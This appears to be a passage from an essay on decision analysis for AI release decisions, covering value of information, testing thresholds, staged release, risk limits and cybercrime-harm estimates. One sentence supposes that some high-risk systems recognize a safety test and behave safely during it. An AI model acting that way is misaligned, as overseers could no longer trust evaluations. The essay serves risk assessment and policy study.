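Suppose the company holds one of two beliefs about p, the probability of an incident. Under the narrow belief, p is either 0.7% or 1.1%, with equal chances. Under the wide belief, p has a 0.8 chance of being 0.1% and a 0.2 chance of being 4.1%. Both average 0.9%, so release has an expected value of 1.00 under either belief.

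Regret is the expected value lost by choosing an option that is not the best under the true inputs. For example, if the true value of p is 4.1%, releasing the system has an expected value of −31 and withholding it has an expected value of 0, so releasing it has a regret of 31.

| Belief | True p | Chance | Value of release | Regret if released | Regret if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.7% | 0.5 | +3 | 0 | 3 |
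| Narrow | 1.1% | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wide | 0.1% | 0.8 | +9 | 0 | 9 |
| Wide | 4.1% | 0.2 | −31 | 31 | 0 |

Release is the wrong choice more often under the narrow belief than under the wide one (half the time versus a fifth), but its average regret is much lower (0.5 versus 6.2).

Withholding has the higher average regret in both cases, at 1.5 and 7.2. Each time, the two options' average regrets differ by 1.00, the same as the gap in their expected values. Chávez and Shachter (2013), in *Decision Flexibility*, prove that the option with the highest expected utility always has the lowest average regret (which they call brittleness). A company that maximizes expected value therefore also minimizes average regret.

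Choosing the other option today would lose the company little on average, as the toss-up argument holds, but under the wide belief either option has an average regret of at least 6.2, which only information can reduce. If the company could learn p before choosing, it would release the system at 0.1% and withhold it at 4.1%, for an average of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 instead of 1.00. The difference, 6.2, is the expected value of perfect information. Under the narrow belief, that value is 0.5. In each case it equals the average regret of the best current option, because perfect information would remove that regret.

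Perfect information here means knowing p, not knowing whether an incident will happen. Foreseeing the incident itself would let the company avoid a loss of 990 in 0.9% of cases, an average gain of 8.91, which is the most any investigation could be worth in this decision. Knowing p is worth the full 8.91 if the company believes there is a 0.9% chance that the system is certain to cause an incident and that it is otherwise certain not to. Release is then the wrong choice less than 1% of the time.

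### Errors that change the action

Regret also explains why more accurate probabilities do not always lead to better decisions. If p is really 0.9%, an estimate of 0.2% is far off, but the company still releases the system and has no regret. With a much closer estimate of 1.05%, the company withholds the system and has a regret of 1.00.

Average probability error does not determine regret, because an error that crosses the decision threshold changes the action, while a larger error on the same side may not. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* and illustrate it with a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube past an object it must not touch. A language model predicts the probability of each possible outcome, and a controller allows the push if the total probability of the hazardous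 outcomes is no higher than a fixed threshold.

Shi and colleagues took an accurate model and trained it further on comparisons in which a judge said which of two described outcomes was closer to what had happened. This training moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulated conditions. Many of these were physically impossible hazards, so the model now overestimated the danger, and the controller mistakenly rejected about 13% of the pushes instead of 1.7%. Decisions lost about 3 points of utility each, compared with those based on a model trained on the same comparisons by a method that accounted for the judge's rule. When the impossible outcomes were removed and both models retrained, the first still misplaced about 29 percentage points more probability than the second, but the average loss of utility was below 1 point.

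The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Shi and colleagues usually treated a hazard as three times as bad as a success was good. When they made it nine times as bad, the model that overestimated danger did better by 5 to 6 points with a moderate amount of training data, because its error served as an accidental safety margin. These results come from one small model and one simulated task, but the relation between error and regret is arithmetic, so it holds for any decision with a threshold.

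### Measuring sensitivity by the value of information

A standard sensitivity analysis would rank the narrow and wide beliefs in the wrong order. Under the narrow belief, p falls just past the 1% break-even value in half of the draws, which reverses the choice. The choice reverses in only a fifth of the draws under the wide belief, but the company should be willing to pay about twelve times as much to resolve that uncertainty.

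Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, object that the usual measures of sensitivity ignore how much would be gained by changing the decision. Distance to a break-even value and the share of draws in which the choice reverses both concern only how likely the decision is to change. The gain from changing it is often small, so these measures can greatly overstate how sensitive a problem is. Felli and Hazen propose using the expected value of perfect information instead, and compare it with the older measures on three decision problems from the medical literature.

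*A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999) expresses the value of perfect information as the probability that the best option changes, multiplied by the average payoff forgone when it does. This value is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the narrow belief and 0.2 × 31 = 6.2 for the wide belief.

They apply this to a 1987 analysis by Plante, Piccirillo and Sofferman of treatments for cancer of the pyriform sinus, a recess beside the larynx. Surgery followed by radiation was the best option, at 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. Using graphs and break-even values, Plante and colleagues judged the choice quite sensitive to how much radiation improves on surgery alone, and somewhat sensitive to four other inputs: deaths from surgery, disease-free survival after surgery, and quality of life after each treatment.

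Felli and Hazen gave the inputs probability distributions based on the published ranges. Perfect information about any one of those five inputs was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. The most valuable single input was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which the original analysis had not called sensitive. Perfect information about all the inputs together was worth 5.6%, or about six weeks. Felli and Hazen consider the problem sensitive to the full set of inputs but mostly not to individual ones, and they leave it to the decision maker to decide what counts as significant. The results depend on the distributions they chose, since the published analysis gave only ranges and comments.

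#### Values that do not add up

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research in health impact modelling* uses separate terms for the value of learning one input (partial perfect information), learning all of them (perfect information) and collecting a particular dataset (sample information). The distinction matters because the value of learning two inputs together is not the sum of their separate values.

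Learning both inputs can be worth more than the sum of what each is worth alone. Suppose p and the loss L can each be 6% above or below their estimates, independently and with equal chances. Neither error alone reverses the choice, so learning either input alone is worth nothing. If both are high, which has a 1 in 4 chance, withholding is better by 0.11, so learning both is worth about 0.03. A one-way analysis would put this small value at zero.

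Learning both p and L can also be worth less than the sum of what each is worth alone. Take the wide belief about p, and let L be 500 or 1,480 with equal chances, independently of p. Learning L alone is worth 1.7, because at 1,480 the company would withhold the system. Learning p alone is worth 6.2, and learning both is worth no more, because once the company knows p, learning L would not change its choice. A company with these beliefs should spend money on testing the system before it debates at length how bad an incident would be.

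The value of information can stay the same even when the preferred option changes. In the earlier lognormal example, release is better if the expert's 0.9% is the mean, and withholding is better if it is the median. Perfect information about p is worth 2.0 in both cases, so the company can decide whether research is worth its price without first settling which one the expert meant.

### Pricing an imperfect test

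No real test reveals p exactly, so the value of perfect information is the most a test could be worth. A test that costs more than that is never worth buying. To justify a cheaper one, the company has to work out what it would do after each result.

On the wide belief, suppose a test flags 90% of high-risk systems (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of low-risk ones (its specificity). The company would release a system the test clears and withhold one it flags.

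| True state | Test result | Probability | Choice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, p = 0.1% | Cleared | 0.72 | Release | +9 |
| Low risk, p = 0.1% | Flagged | 0.08 | Withhold | 0 |
| High risk, p = 4.1% | Cleared | 0.02 | Release | −31 |
| High risk, p = 4.1% | Flagged | 0.18 | Withhold | 0 |

The expected value with the test is 0.72 × 9 − 0.02 × 31 = 5.86. Releasing the system untested is worth 1.00, so the test is worth 4.86 before subtracting its cost, which is more than three quarters of the value of perfect information.

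Under the narrow belief, a test with the same error rates is worth only 0.30, and it would need far more trials. If each trial represented a whole release, a test that passes only when none of 56 trials causes harm would distinguish a 0.1% chance of harm from a 4.1% chance slightly better than the test above. Distinguishing 0.7% from 1.1% with 90% accuracy would take roughly 3,600 trials.

Each further batch of trials adds less value. Under the wide belief, the first 56 trials are worth 5.2, and another 56 would add only 0.6, even if the company used the best rule for acting on the combined results. The cost of each trial may well stay the same, so the company should stop when the next batch would cost more than it adds, even if the results have not reached a conventional level of confidence.

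#### When to test

Whether the test is worth buying depends on h, the chance that the system is in the high-risk state. If the test costs 1, in the same units as the utilities, the expected values are

release untested: 9 − 40h

test first: 7.1 − 11.2h

withhold untested: 0

Releasing the system untested and testing it first have equal expected value at h = 1.9/28.8 = 6.6%. Testing and withholding have equal expected value at h = 7.1/11.2 = 63.4%. The company should therefore release the system untested if h is below 6.6%, test it if h is between the two values, and withhold it without testing if h is above 63.4%. At h = 20%, testing has an expected value of 4.86 after its cost.

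Pauker and Kassirer derived this pair of boundaries for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. They call the lower one the testing threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold. Their formulas depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment. A test for a disease can injure the patient, and a safety test can also do harm, such as by causing delay or letting attack methods leak.

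Without a test, release and withholding tie at a single boundary, h = 22.5%. The test is worth most at that point, 5.58 before its cost. At higher or lower values of h, the company is already more confident about which option is right, so a result is less likely to improve its choice. The toss-up argument is therefore backwards when a useful test exists, because this test is worth most at a tie, even though the choice between the two options matters least there.

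A cheaper test is worth running over a wider range of h, but even a free test has no value to the company when h is below 3.1% or above 72.3%, because the result couldn't change its decision. Below 3.1%, a flagged system would still probably be low-risk, and release would still be the better option. Above 72.3%, even a cleared system would be too risky to release.

The decision to test also depends much less on precise estimates than the decision to release. At h = 20%, testing is still better than releasing untested if the test's sensitivity is only 28% and its specificity is 90%, or if its specificity is only 37% and its sensitivity is 90%. If half of the high-risk systems that the test would otherwise flag recognize it and behave safely, sensitivity falls to 45%, but the test is still worth 2.07 before its cost. The company doesn't need a precise value for h either. If its experts can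 say only that h is between 10% and 40%, they will disagree about whether to release or withhold an untested system, but testing is best over the whole range.

The same boundaries determine whether to test again. A clear result lowers the chance that the system is high-risk from 20% to 2.7%, which is below the lower boundary for testing. A flagged result raises it to 69%, which is above the upper boundary, so the company should stop after one test either way. A second test of a flagged system would be worth running only if it cost less than about 0.35 and its errors were independent of the first test's, which they would not be if it repeated the same prompts.

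When two options are nearly tied for a mixed group, testing can still be clearly worthwhile for some of its members. *To Biopsy or Not to Biopsy in suspected Herpes Simplex Encephalitis* (Sawyer, Ellner and Ransohoff, 1988) compared brain biopsy with immediate antiviral treatment. Immediate treatment was slightly better for most patients, but biopsy was useful for those with low glucose in their spinal fluid, because they may have a very high risk of other treatable conditions, such as tuberculosis or a brain abscess. The glucose reading that identified these patients came from a lumbar puncture, which is far less drastic than brain surgery. A company could likewise use a quick screen of all its systems to decide which ones need an expensive evaluation.

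### Waiting

A company can also put off the decision. Suppose the benefits and risks of a release build up evenly over a year, and the company will learn which state the system is in after about ten weeks, a fifth of the year. If it waits, it gives up the first fifth of the benefit and then releases the system only if p is low. On the wide belief, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 9 = 5.76.

Waiting has an expected value of 5.76. If the company can't withdraw the system after release, releasing now is worth 1.00, so waiting is far better. If it can, it may release the system today and withdraw it after ten weeks if the results are bad. The loss from a high-risk system is then a fifth of 31, or 6.2, and the expected value of releasing now is 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 6.2 = 5.96. This is slightly better than waiting, and the difference of 0.20 is the expected value of the first ten weeks alone.

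So if the company can fully reverse a release, the release needs to pass the ordinary break-even test only for the period until the news arrives. If the company can't reverse it, the release must be good enough to justify losing the chance to act on that news, which is worth 4.96 here.

Withdrawing a system may not undo its effects. Users may have kept instructions that could still lead to an incident months later. If withdrawal removes only half of the remaining risk, the value of releasing now falls from 5.96 to 2.7, and waiting is better again. Irreversible harm makes waiting more valuable when the company will learn something in the meantime, what it learns could change its choice, and acting on that information after a release would come too late to prevent much of the harm.

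If the ten weeks bring no news, waiting gains nothing and loses a fifth of the value of release. Even if good news is coming, waiting is better than an irreversible release only if the news arrives before 86% of the year has passed on the wide belief, or 33% on the narrow belief. The losses from waiting can also be irreversible, for example if the system would have helped patients who can't wait ten weeks.

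Chávez and Shachter define flexibility similarly, as the ability to achieve greater value when missing but knowable information becomes available later. They also propose comparing how well options hold up as beliefs change by averaging each option's regret over all probabilities from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. This works poorly for rare harms because it treats an incident probability of 50% as just as plausible as one of 0.5%. As a result, release has an average regret of 490 and withholding has one of 0.05. Chávez and Shachter intend the equal weights as a neutral baseline, but a company with any evidence about its system has better weights to use.

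Chávez and Shachter's distinction between known and unknown uncertainties is more useful here. A company can put a price on learning p because it has already identified p as something it doesn't know, but it can't do this for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Chávez and Shachter suggest that how an option performs under known uncertainties gives clues about how it will perform under unknown ones. The ability to withdraw a system is a plausible example, since it would also help against a failure that no one had listed.

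### Releasing to fewer people

In the earlier version, vetted access is worth 1.5 if no incident occurs. Permanent vetted access has a lower expected value than full release, but the company can also use vetted access as a first stage, then either open the system to everyone or shut it down.

The table compares this with the other options. The last three rows assume that the company knows the true state after ten weeks, and the two rows that involve withdrawing access assume that withdrawal ends the risk.

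| Option | Narrow belief | Wide belief |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |
| Full release that cannot be withdrawn | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vetted access all year | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Test at a cost of 1, then decide | 0.30 | 4.86 |
| Wait ten weeks, then decide | 1.20 | 5.76 |
| Vetted access for ten weeks, then decide | 1.32 | 5.88 |
| Full release now, withdrawn after ten weeks if p is high | 1.40 | 5.96 |

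The first three options have the same value under both beliefs because their value depends only on the average of p. An analysis that compared only those three would rank full release first. The other four do much better under the wide belief because they let the company act on what it learns.

Adding vetted access as an option also changes the value of information. Under the narrow belief, perfect information was worth 0.5 when the company could only release the system fully or withhold it. With vetted access available, it is worth 0.70, because vetted access, at 0.41, is better than withholding if p turns out to be 1.1%. A company that estimates a test's value before listing its options may therefore get it wrong.

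All the figures for staged release assume that the company learns the true state in ten weeks, and an absence of incidents would not be enough to establish it. A high-risk system under vetted access has less than a 0.1% chance of causing an incident in that time, so if none occurs, the probability that the system is high-risk falls only from 20% to 19.99%. Even ten weeks of full release without an incident would lower it only to 19.9%. The company needs to look for signs that are much more common than incidents, such as partly successful attempts at misuse, and to know roughly how often a low-risk system would produce the same signs.

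## Applying a fixed limit on risk

So far, the company has been free to choose whichever option has the highest expected value. With a fixed risk limit of 1%, it may release a system with an estimated risk of 0.99% but not one with an estimated risk of 1.01%, however useful that system is.

With the base-case benefit of 10 and loss of 990, a 1% limit equals the break-even probability, so it forbids only releases that the company should reject anyway. For a system with a benefit of 100 and the same loss, the break-even probability is 9.2%. Releasing that system at an estimated risk of 1.01% has an expected value of 89, but the limit prevents it, although an estimate 0.02 percentage points lower would permit it. If the benefit is only 5, release at a risk of 0.99% has an expected value of −4.85, so the company should withhold the system even though the limit permits release.

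The toss-up argument therefore doesn't apply to fixed limits. The two options can differ greatly in value at a limit, so a very small error in the estimated risk can lead to a large loss of value.

### The loss that a limit implies

Anyone who sets a limit makes a judgement about the stakes, whether or not they state it. The break-even formula recovers that judgement if p is set to the limit and the loss is left unknown:

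L = B(1 − p)/p

With a benefit of 10, a 1% limit implies a loss of 10 × 0.99/0.01 = 990, and a 0.1% limit implies a loss of 10 × 0.999/0.001 = 9,990.

| Limit | Implied loss if the benefit is 10 | Implied loss if the benefit is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 9,900 |
| 0.5% | 1,990 | 19,900 |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 99,900 |

By the standard of expected value, a company that puts the loss at 990 and also adopts a limit of 0.1% contradicts itself. It would have to withhold a system with a risk of 0.2%, even though releasing it has an expected value of +8. One of the two numbers may leave something out. The 990 might cover lawsuits and lost business but not the harm to people outside the company, in which case 9,990 could be closer to the truth. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limits because most of the harm would fall on the public.

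As the two columns show, applying the same 1% limit to every system implies that an incident is ten times as bad when the system is ten times as useful, which is implausible. A regulator might accept this to keep the rule simple, or set different limits for different kinds of system.

Existing limits differ by far more than a factor of ten. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on industry and country. If these limits reflected costs and benefits, and the activities were equally beneficial, the strictest regulator would be treating 1,000 deaths as 100,000 times as bad as the most lenient one does. A simpler explanation is that few regulators derived their limits this way. Most seem to have copied limits from elsewhere.

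Some of the variation is deliberate. The Dutch limit for nuclear accidents allows ten deaths with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, but 100 deaths only with a probability of 1 in 10 million. If the benefit is the same, this implies that an accident with ten times as many deaths is a hundred times as bad. Maritime regulators started from benefits instead. They took aviation's safety record as acceptable, used company revenues to estimate the industry's benefit per expected death, and applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenues may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

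### Which number has to be below the limit

A 1% limit can't be applied until someone chooses which statistic to compare with it. The table uses the four beliefs from earlier sections, two of which come from the expert who said "about 0.9%, but it could be as high as 2.7%".

| Belief about p | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Chance that p exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 0.7% or 1.1%, equal chances | 0.90% | anywhere from 0.7% to 1.1% | 1.1% | 50% |
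| Wide: 0.1% with chance 0.8, 4.1% with chance 0.2 | 0.90% | 0.10% | 4.1% | 20% |
| Lognormal, 0.9% is the mean | 0.90% | 0.72% | 2.2% | 31% |
| Lognormal, 0.9% is the median | 1.05% | 0.90% | 2.3% | 43% |

If the mean has to be below 1%, the first three beliefs pass and the last fails. If the median has to be below 1%, all four pass. If the company has to be 95% sure the risk is below 1%, all four fail. The wide belief passes on its mean even though there is a one-in-five chance the true risk is about four times the limit.

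The mean is the most defensible figure to call "the risk". If the company held the wide belief about each of a thousand systems and released them all, it should expect about nine to cause an incident. The median has no comparable meaning, and it does not change with how high the probabilities in the bad tail are.

But a rule based on the mean gives a company that is eager to release a reason not to test. Under the wide belief, the system passes untested. If the company runs the test from the previous section, which is right 90% of the time, a clear result lowers the mean to 0.21% and the system still passes, but a flagged result raises the mean to 2.9% and the system fails. Under the 95% rule, the company has a reason to test. The untested system fails, but it would pass after a clear result, which lowers the chance that it is high-risk to 2.7%.

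The 95% rule has a gap too, because it ignores how bad the remaining 5% could be. Suppose there is a 96% chance that a system's risk is 0.1% and a 4% chance that it is 50%. The system passes, although its mean risk is 2.1%. The rule can also be much stricter than a limit on the mean. In the 300-trial test, one harmful result raised the upper bound to 1.6%, while the expected rate was 0.66%. A regulator who wants to control the number of incidents and also make companies test could set limits on both the mean and the upper bound, and the two limits need not be equal.

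### Arguments for and against limits

Koessler and colleagues favour limits on risk mainly because they apply directly to harm. A capability threshold is only a proxy for harm, so it can stop a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Setting limits for different risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company compare its spending on safety across those risks. Otherwise it might accept much more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. A limit also commits the company to act on its risk estimate. The company can still choose the cheapest way to get below the limit, whereas a rule prescribing particular safeguards might soon be out of date.

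The main objection to fixed limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks well. Limits also require decisions about how to value a life and which of a general-purpose technology's many effects to count. Koessler and colleagues answered that companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they release a model. They concluded in 2024 that limits should inform release decisions without determining them, and that companies should use limits to help set capability thresholds and then rely mostly on those thresholds.

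The law now covers part of that advice. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). These definitions specify the severity of the harm but not its probability. Methods for estimating risk have also developed, notably in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Company practice has changed less. Murray and colleagues observe that companies' frameworks still set thresholds for capabilities rather than risk, and Anterola and colleagues describe those thresholds as ad hoc, with little justification. Most companies have therefore adopted the capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommended without first setting the risk limits that were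 supposed to justify them.

#### What the European code asks for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary 2025 code of practice that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to describe and justify their criteria for accepting a risk, including a series of risk tiers, and to state which safeguards each tier would require. They also estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. Before putting a model on the market, they determine whether its risks are acceptable, and if not, they add safeguards and assess it again.

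According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code lets companies choose how much risk to accept but requires them to define the tiers in advance, in measurable terms based on model capabilities. This prevents a company from relaxing its standard after seeing the result, but two companies could still reach opposite decisions about identical models. The code also calls for a safety margin when companies apply their criteria, to allow for uncertainty in the assessment and the safeguards.

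#### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap between the limit and the highest estimate the company will accept. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin for harms that are more severe or harder to reverse. Its size should depend on how wrong the estimate could be. If the 95% interval reaches three times the median, as in the lognormal example, the median has to be below 0.40% for the company to be 95% sure that the risk is below 1%.

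With the margin, permission to release the system still changes abruptly, but at a lower estimated risk. The company may release the system at a median of 0.39% but not at 0.41%, even though releasing it is worth about 5.3 there. Under the original 1% limit, with the base-case stakes, the two options were nearly equal in value at the point where the permission changed.

Margins also multiply if several people add them without telling one another. Suppose each of the five estimates in the chain behind the 0.9% is deliberately 20% too high. Their product is then about 2.5 times what it would be without the margins. If the company also requires the result to be below 0.40%, the estimate without margins would have to be below 0.16% to pass. Keeping margins out of the stage estimates and applying one stated margin at the end is better because readers can see that margin and question it.

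#### Estimates that land just below the limit

As Koessler and colleagues point out, a limit set in advance gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate. In a close case, very little bias is enough to bring the estimate under the limit. If the honest estimate is 1.05%, lowering the probability of each of the five stages by 1% of its value brings the product to 0.9985%, and no reviewer could show that changes this small were wrong.

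Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies use more outside assessors and ask different people about different stages. Separating the stages helps because someone who sees only one stage can't easily aim for a particular overall risk estimate. It doesn't help if the company chooses whose answers to use, or adjusts the model's structure after seeing the overall estimate.

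A company can also get below a limit by changing what the limit covers. A total risk of 1.2% becomes two acceptable risks of 0.6% if the company assesses cyberattacks and biological attacks separately against the same 1% limit. American regulators of rocket launches avoided this by adjusting the limit when they changed its scope. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The same problem arises when a limit applies to each release separately. Ten releases a year at 0.9% each are all below a 1% limit, but together they give an 8.6% chance of at least one incident if the risks are independent.

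All these manoeuvres work because so much changes at a single point. Many industries make the change more gradual by using two limits. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, operators must usually keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues also suggest that exceeding a limit could require a company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run further evaluations. For the system with a benefit of 100, an estimate of 1.01% might then lead to a compulsory test that costs 1 instead of the loss of 89, so the company would have less to gain from lowering the estimate slightly.

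### A limit applied to cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues break a risk into the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a means of attack.
2. Divide each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate: the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage.
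3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how those indicators change the quantities in step 2.
6. Combine everything by simulation.

Each expert gives a most likely value and an interval, so the result is a distribution of harm. It can support a statement such as "we are 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion", which would justify holding a model back. To justify releasing the model under a strict limit, the company would need to be 90% confident that expected annual damage will be below $1 billion.

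Anterola and colleagues use this structure to estimate how much public access to a model would add to cybercrime. They start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. Phishing for passwords, for example, accounts for $80 billion (80 million attempts × a 10% success rate × $10,000 per success).

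Next they estimate the additional attempts that AI would make possible. For phishing, they assume 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these succeed:

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The estimated additional harm from ransomware against large companies is $12 billion, assuming 5,000 more attempts, a 60% success rate and $4 million of harm per success. The 60% comes from a test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. The estimated additional harm from all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year.

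That figure is for public access through an API, the interface that lets outside software use a model. For every other release condition, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure multiplier, the ratio of harm under that condition to harm under public access. The multipliers for filtered and vetted access differ between five classes of attacker, from unskilled criminals to states.

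| Release condition | Exposure multiplier | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights (anyone can download the model) | 2 | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
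| Vetted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use | about 0 | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues treat less than $1 billion a year as acceptable. They describe this limit as an order-of-magnitude reference because it comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total. Public access exceeds the limit for every baseline, and internal use is below it. Vetted access is also below the limit in the table, but they do not consider that settled because nobody has audited the safeguards on which the multipliers depend.

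#### How close vetted access is to the limit

The break-even multiplier is the share of public exposure at which the added harm equals the limit:

$1 billion/$67.9 billion = 1.5%

The table's estimate for vetted access, $0.32 billion, is 0.47% of the harm from public access, so the harm would reach the limit if exposure were about 3.2 times the estimate. If cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year, the break-even multiplier falls to 0.74%, and exposure could be only 1.6 times the estimate. If it costs $100 billion, the break-even multiplier is 7.4%, and exposure could be about 16 times the estimate. Under a stricter limit of $500 million, which the paper also considers, vetted access passes at the central baseline and fails at the highest one.

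A factor of 1.6 or even 3.2 is small when no measurements support the estimate. Skilled criminal groups that attack companies account for half of the harm under vetted access, and the paper assigns them a multiplier of 0.9%. If the other multipliers are right, the harm reaches $1 billion when this one is 4.7%, or 1.9% with the highest baseline. So the result depends on whether vetting blocks about 98% or 99% of these groups' exposure, and they have the means to use front companies or stolen accounts.

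The paper calculates each multiplier by multiplying four factors and adding a fifth. The four factors are the attackers' access, the capability that remains after safeguards, the speed at which attackers can use the model and the chance that monitoring misses them. The fifth is leakage, such as theft of the model. Because leakage is added rather than multiplied, better vetting and monitoring don't reduce it. Leakage equal to 1.5% of public exposure would use up the whole allowance, even if no attacker passed the vetting.

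#### How firm the result for public access is

The verdict on public access does not depend on the exact cost of cybercrime. That baseline cost would have to fall to $7.4 billion a year before the added harm fell to $1 billion, and the FBI alone received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. The verdict also does not depend on the model's assumption that AI gives defenders no help. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from simpler kinds of attack, such as phishing, about $18 billion of added harm would remain.

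The result depends much more on the assumed effect of AI. If every assumed increase in attempts were 68 times too large, so that phishing attempts rose by 0.3% instead of 20%, public access would be just within the limit. The increases are guesses, so even an error that large is possible. Under the same assumptions, the calculation gives $49.9 billion of added harm for an earlier model that never completed the simulated attack. The limit would therefore have ruled out public access to models far weaker than Mythos Preview. Either $1 billion is a very strict limit for a worldwide annual total, or the assumed effect of AI on common crimes is too large.

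Data on cybercrime might eventually help to choose between these explanations. Murray and colleagues see one advantage of numerical estimates as being that people can compare them with what happens. Here the prediction is that worldwide losses will rise by about 14%, which would be hard to detect because estimates of the total vary by a factor of ten.

The limit also leaves out the benefits of release. If a dollar of harm counts the same as a dollar of benefit, a limit of $1 billion agrees with a break-even analysis only when the release is worth $1 billion a year. A break-even analysis would favour public access if it were worth $100 billion, even with $67.9 billion of added harm. It would reject vetted access if that were worth only $200 million, even though vetted access is within the limit.

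Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative priors that they chose themselves, and they do not offer the result as a release decision. They fitted the losses from the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so these are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Their simulated attack gives a 60% chance that a skilled attack on a company succeeds, while multiplying the probabilities for the stages of an attack gives 8.4%. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion for public access and about $0.18 billion for vetted access. The paper reports only single values and leaves the simulation that Murray and colleagues call for to later work, so it gives no probability that vetted access is within the limit.

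### When a developer cannot rule out a crossing

When a model is close to a capability threshold, developers have to decide where the burden of proof lies, and they have often chosen caution. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, and it kept that classification for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in 2026. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" risk in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

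OpenAI faced a similar question about cyberattacks in August 2026. Its highest cyber threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra met this definition. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

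*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September, further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra did meet the threshold. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release, with the most advanced cyber capabilities going first to a small group of testers.

Acting on "cannot rule out" amounts to comparing an upper bound on the risk with the threshold. This makes sense when a false alarm does little harm. Suppose extra safeguards reduce utility by 1 but would avert an expected loss of 31 if the system is high-risk. They are worth having whenever the probability that the system is high-risk exceeds 1/31, or about 3.2%. Forbidding release would require a higher probability, because a false alarm would also forfeit the system's benefits.

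Anterola and colleagues instead put the burden of proof on showing that a model can carry out the attack. They propose a minimum threshold for all developers that would trigger safeguards when the lower confidence bound on a model's rate of completing the simulated network attack is above zero. They intend this to prevent a single lucky run from triggering safeguards, but with the exact method they specify, one success is enough to put the lower bound above zero. For one success in ten attempts, the bound is 0.25%.

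The proposed rule's failure to trigger is also weak evidence of safety. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 5% would take 59 failures in a row. Success is more likely when the model has more computing power per attempt, so Anterola and colleagues want the rule to fix that amount as well.

Their strongest argument for a shared threshold is a case from April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but no formal safeguards followed under Anthropic's policy because it had no cyber threshold. The more capable model was further from any reasonable threshold, so a close estimate does not explain the difference in response.

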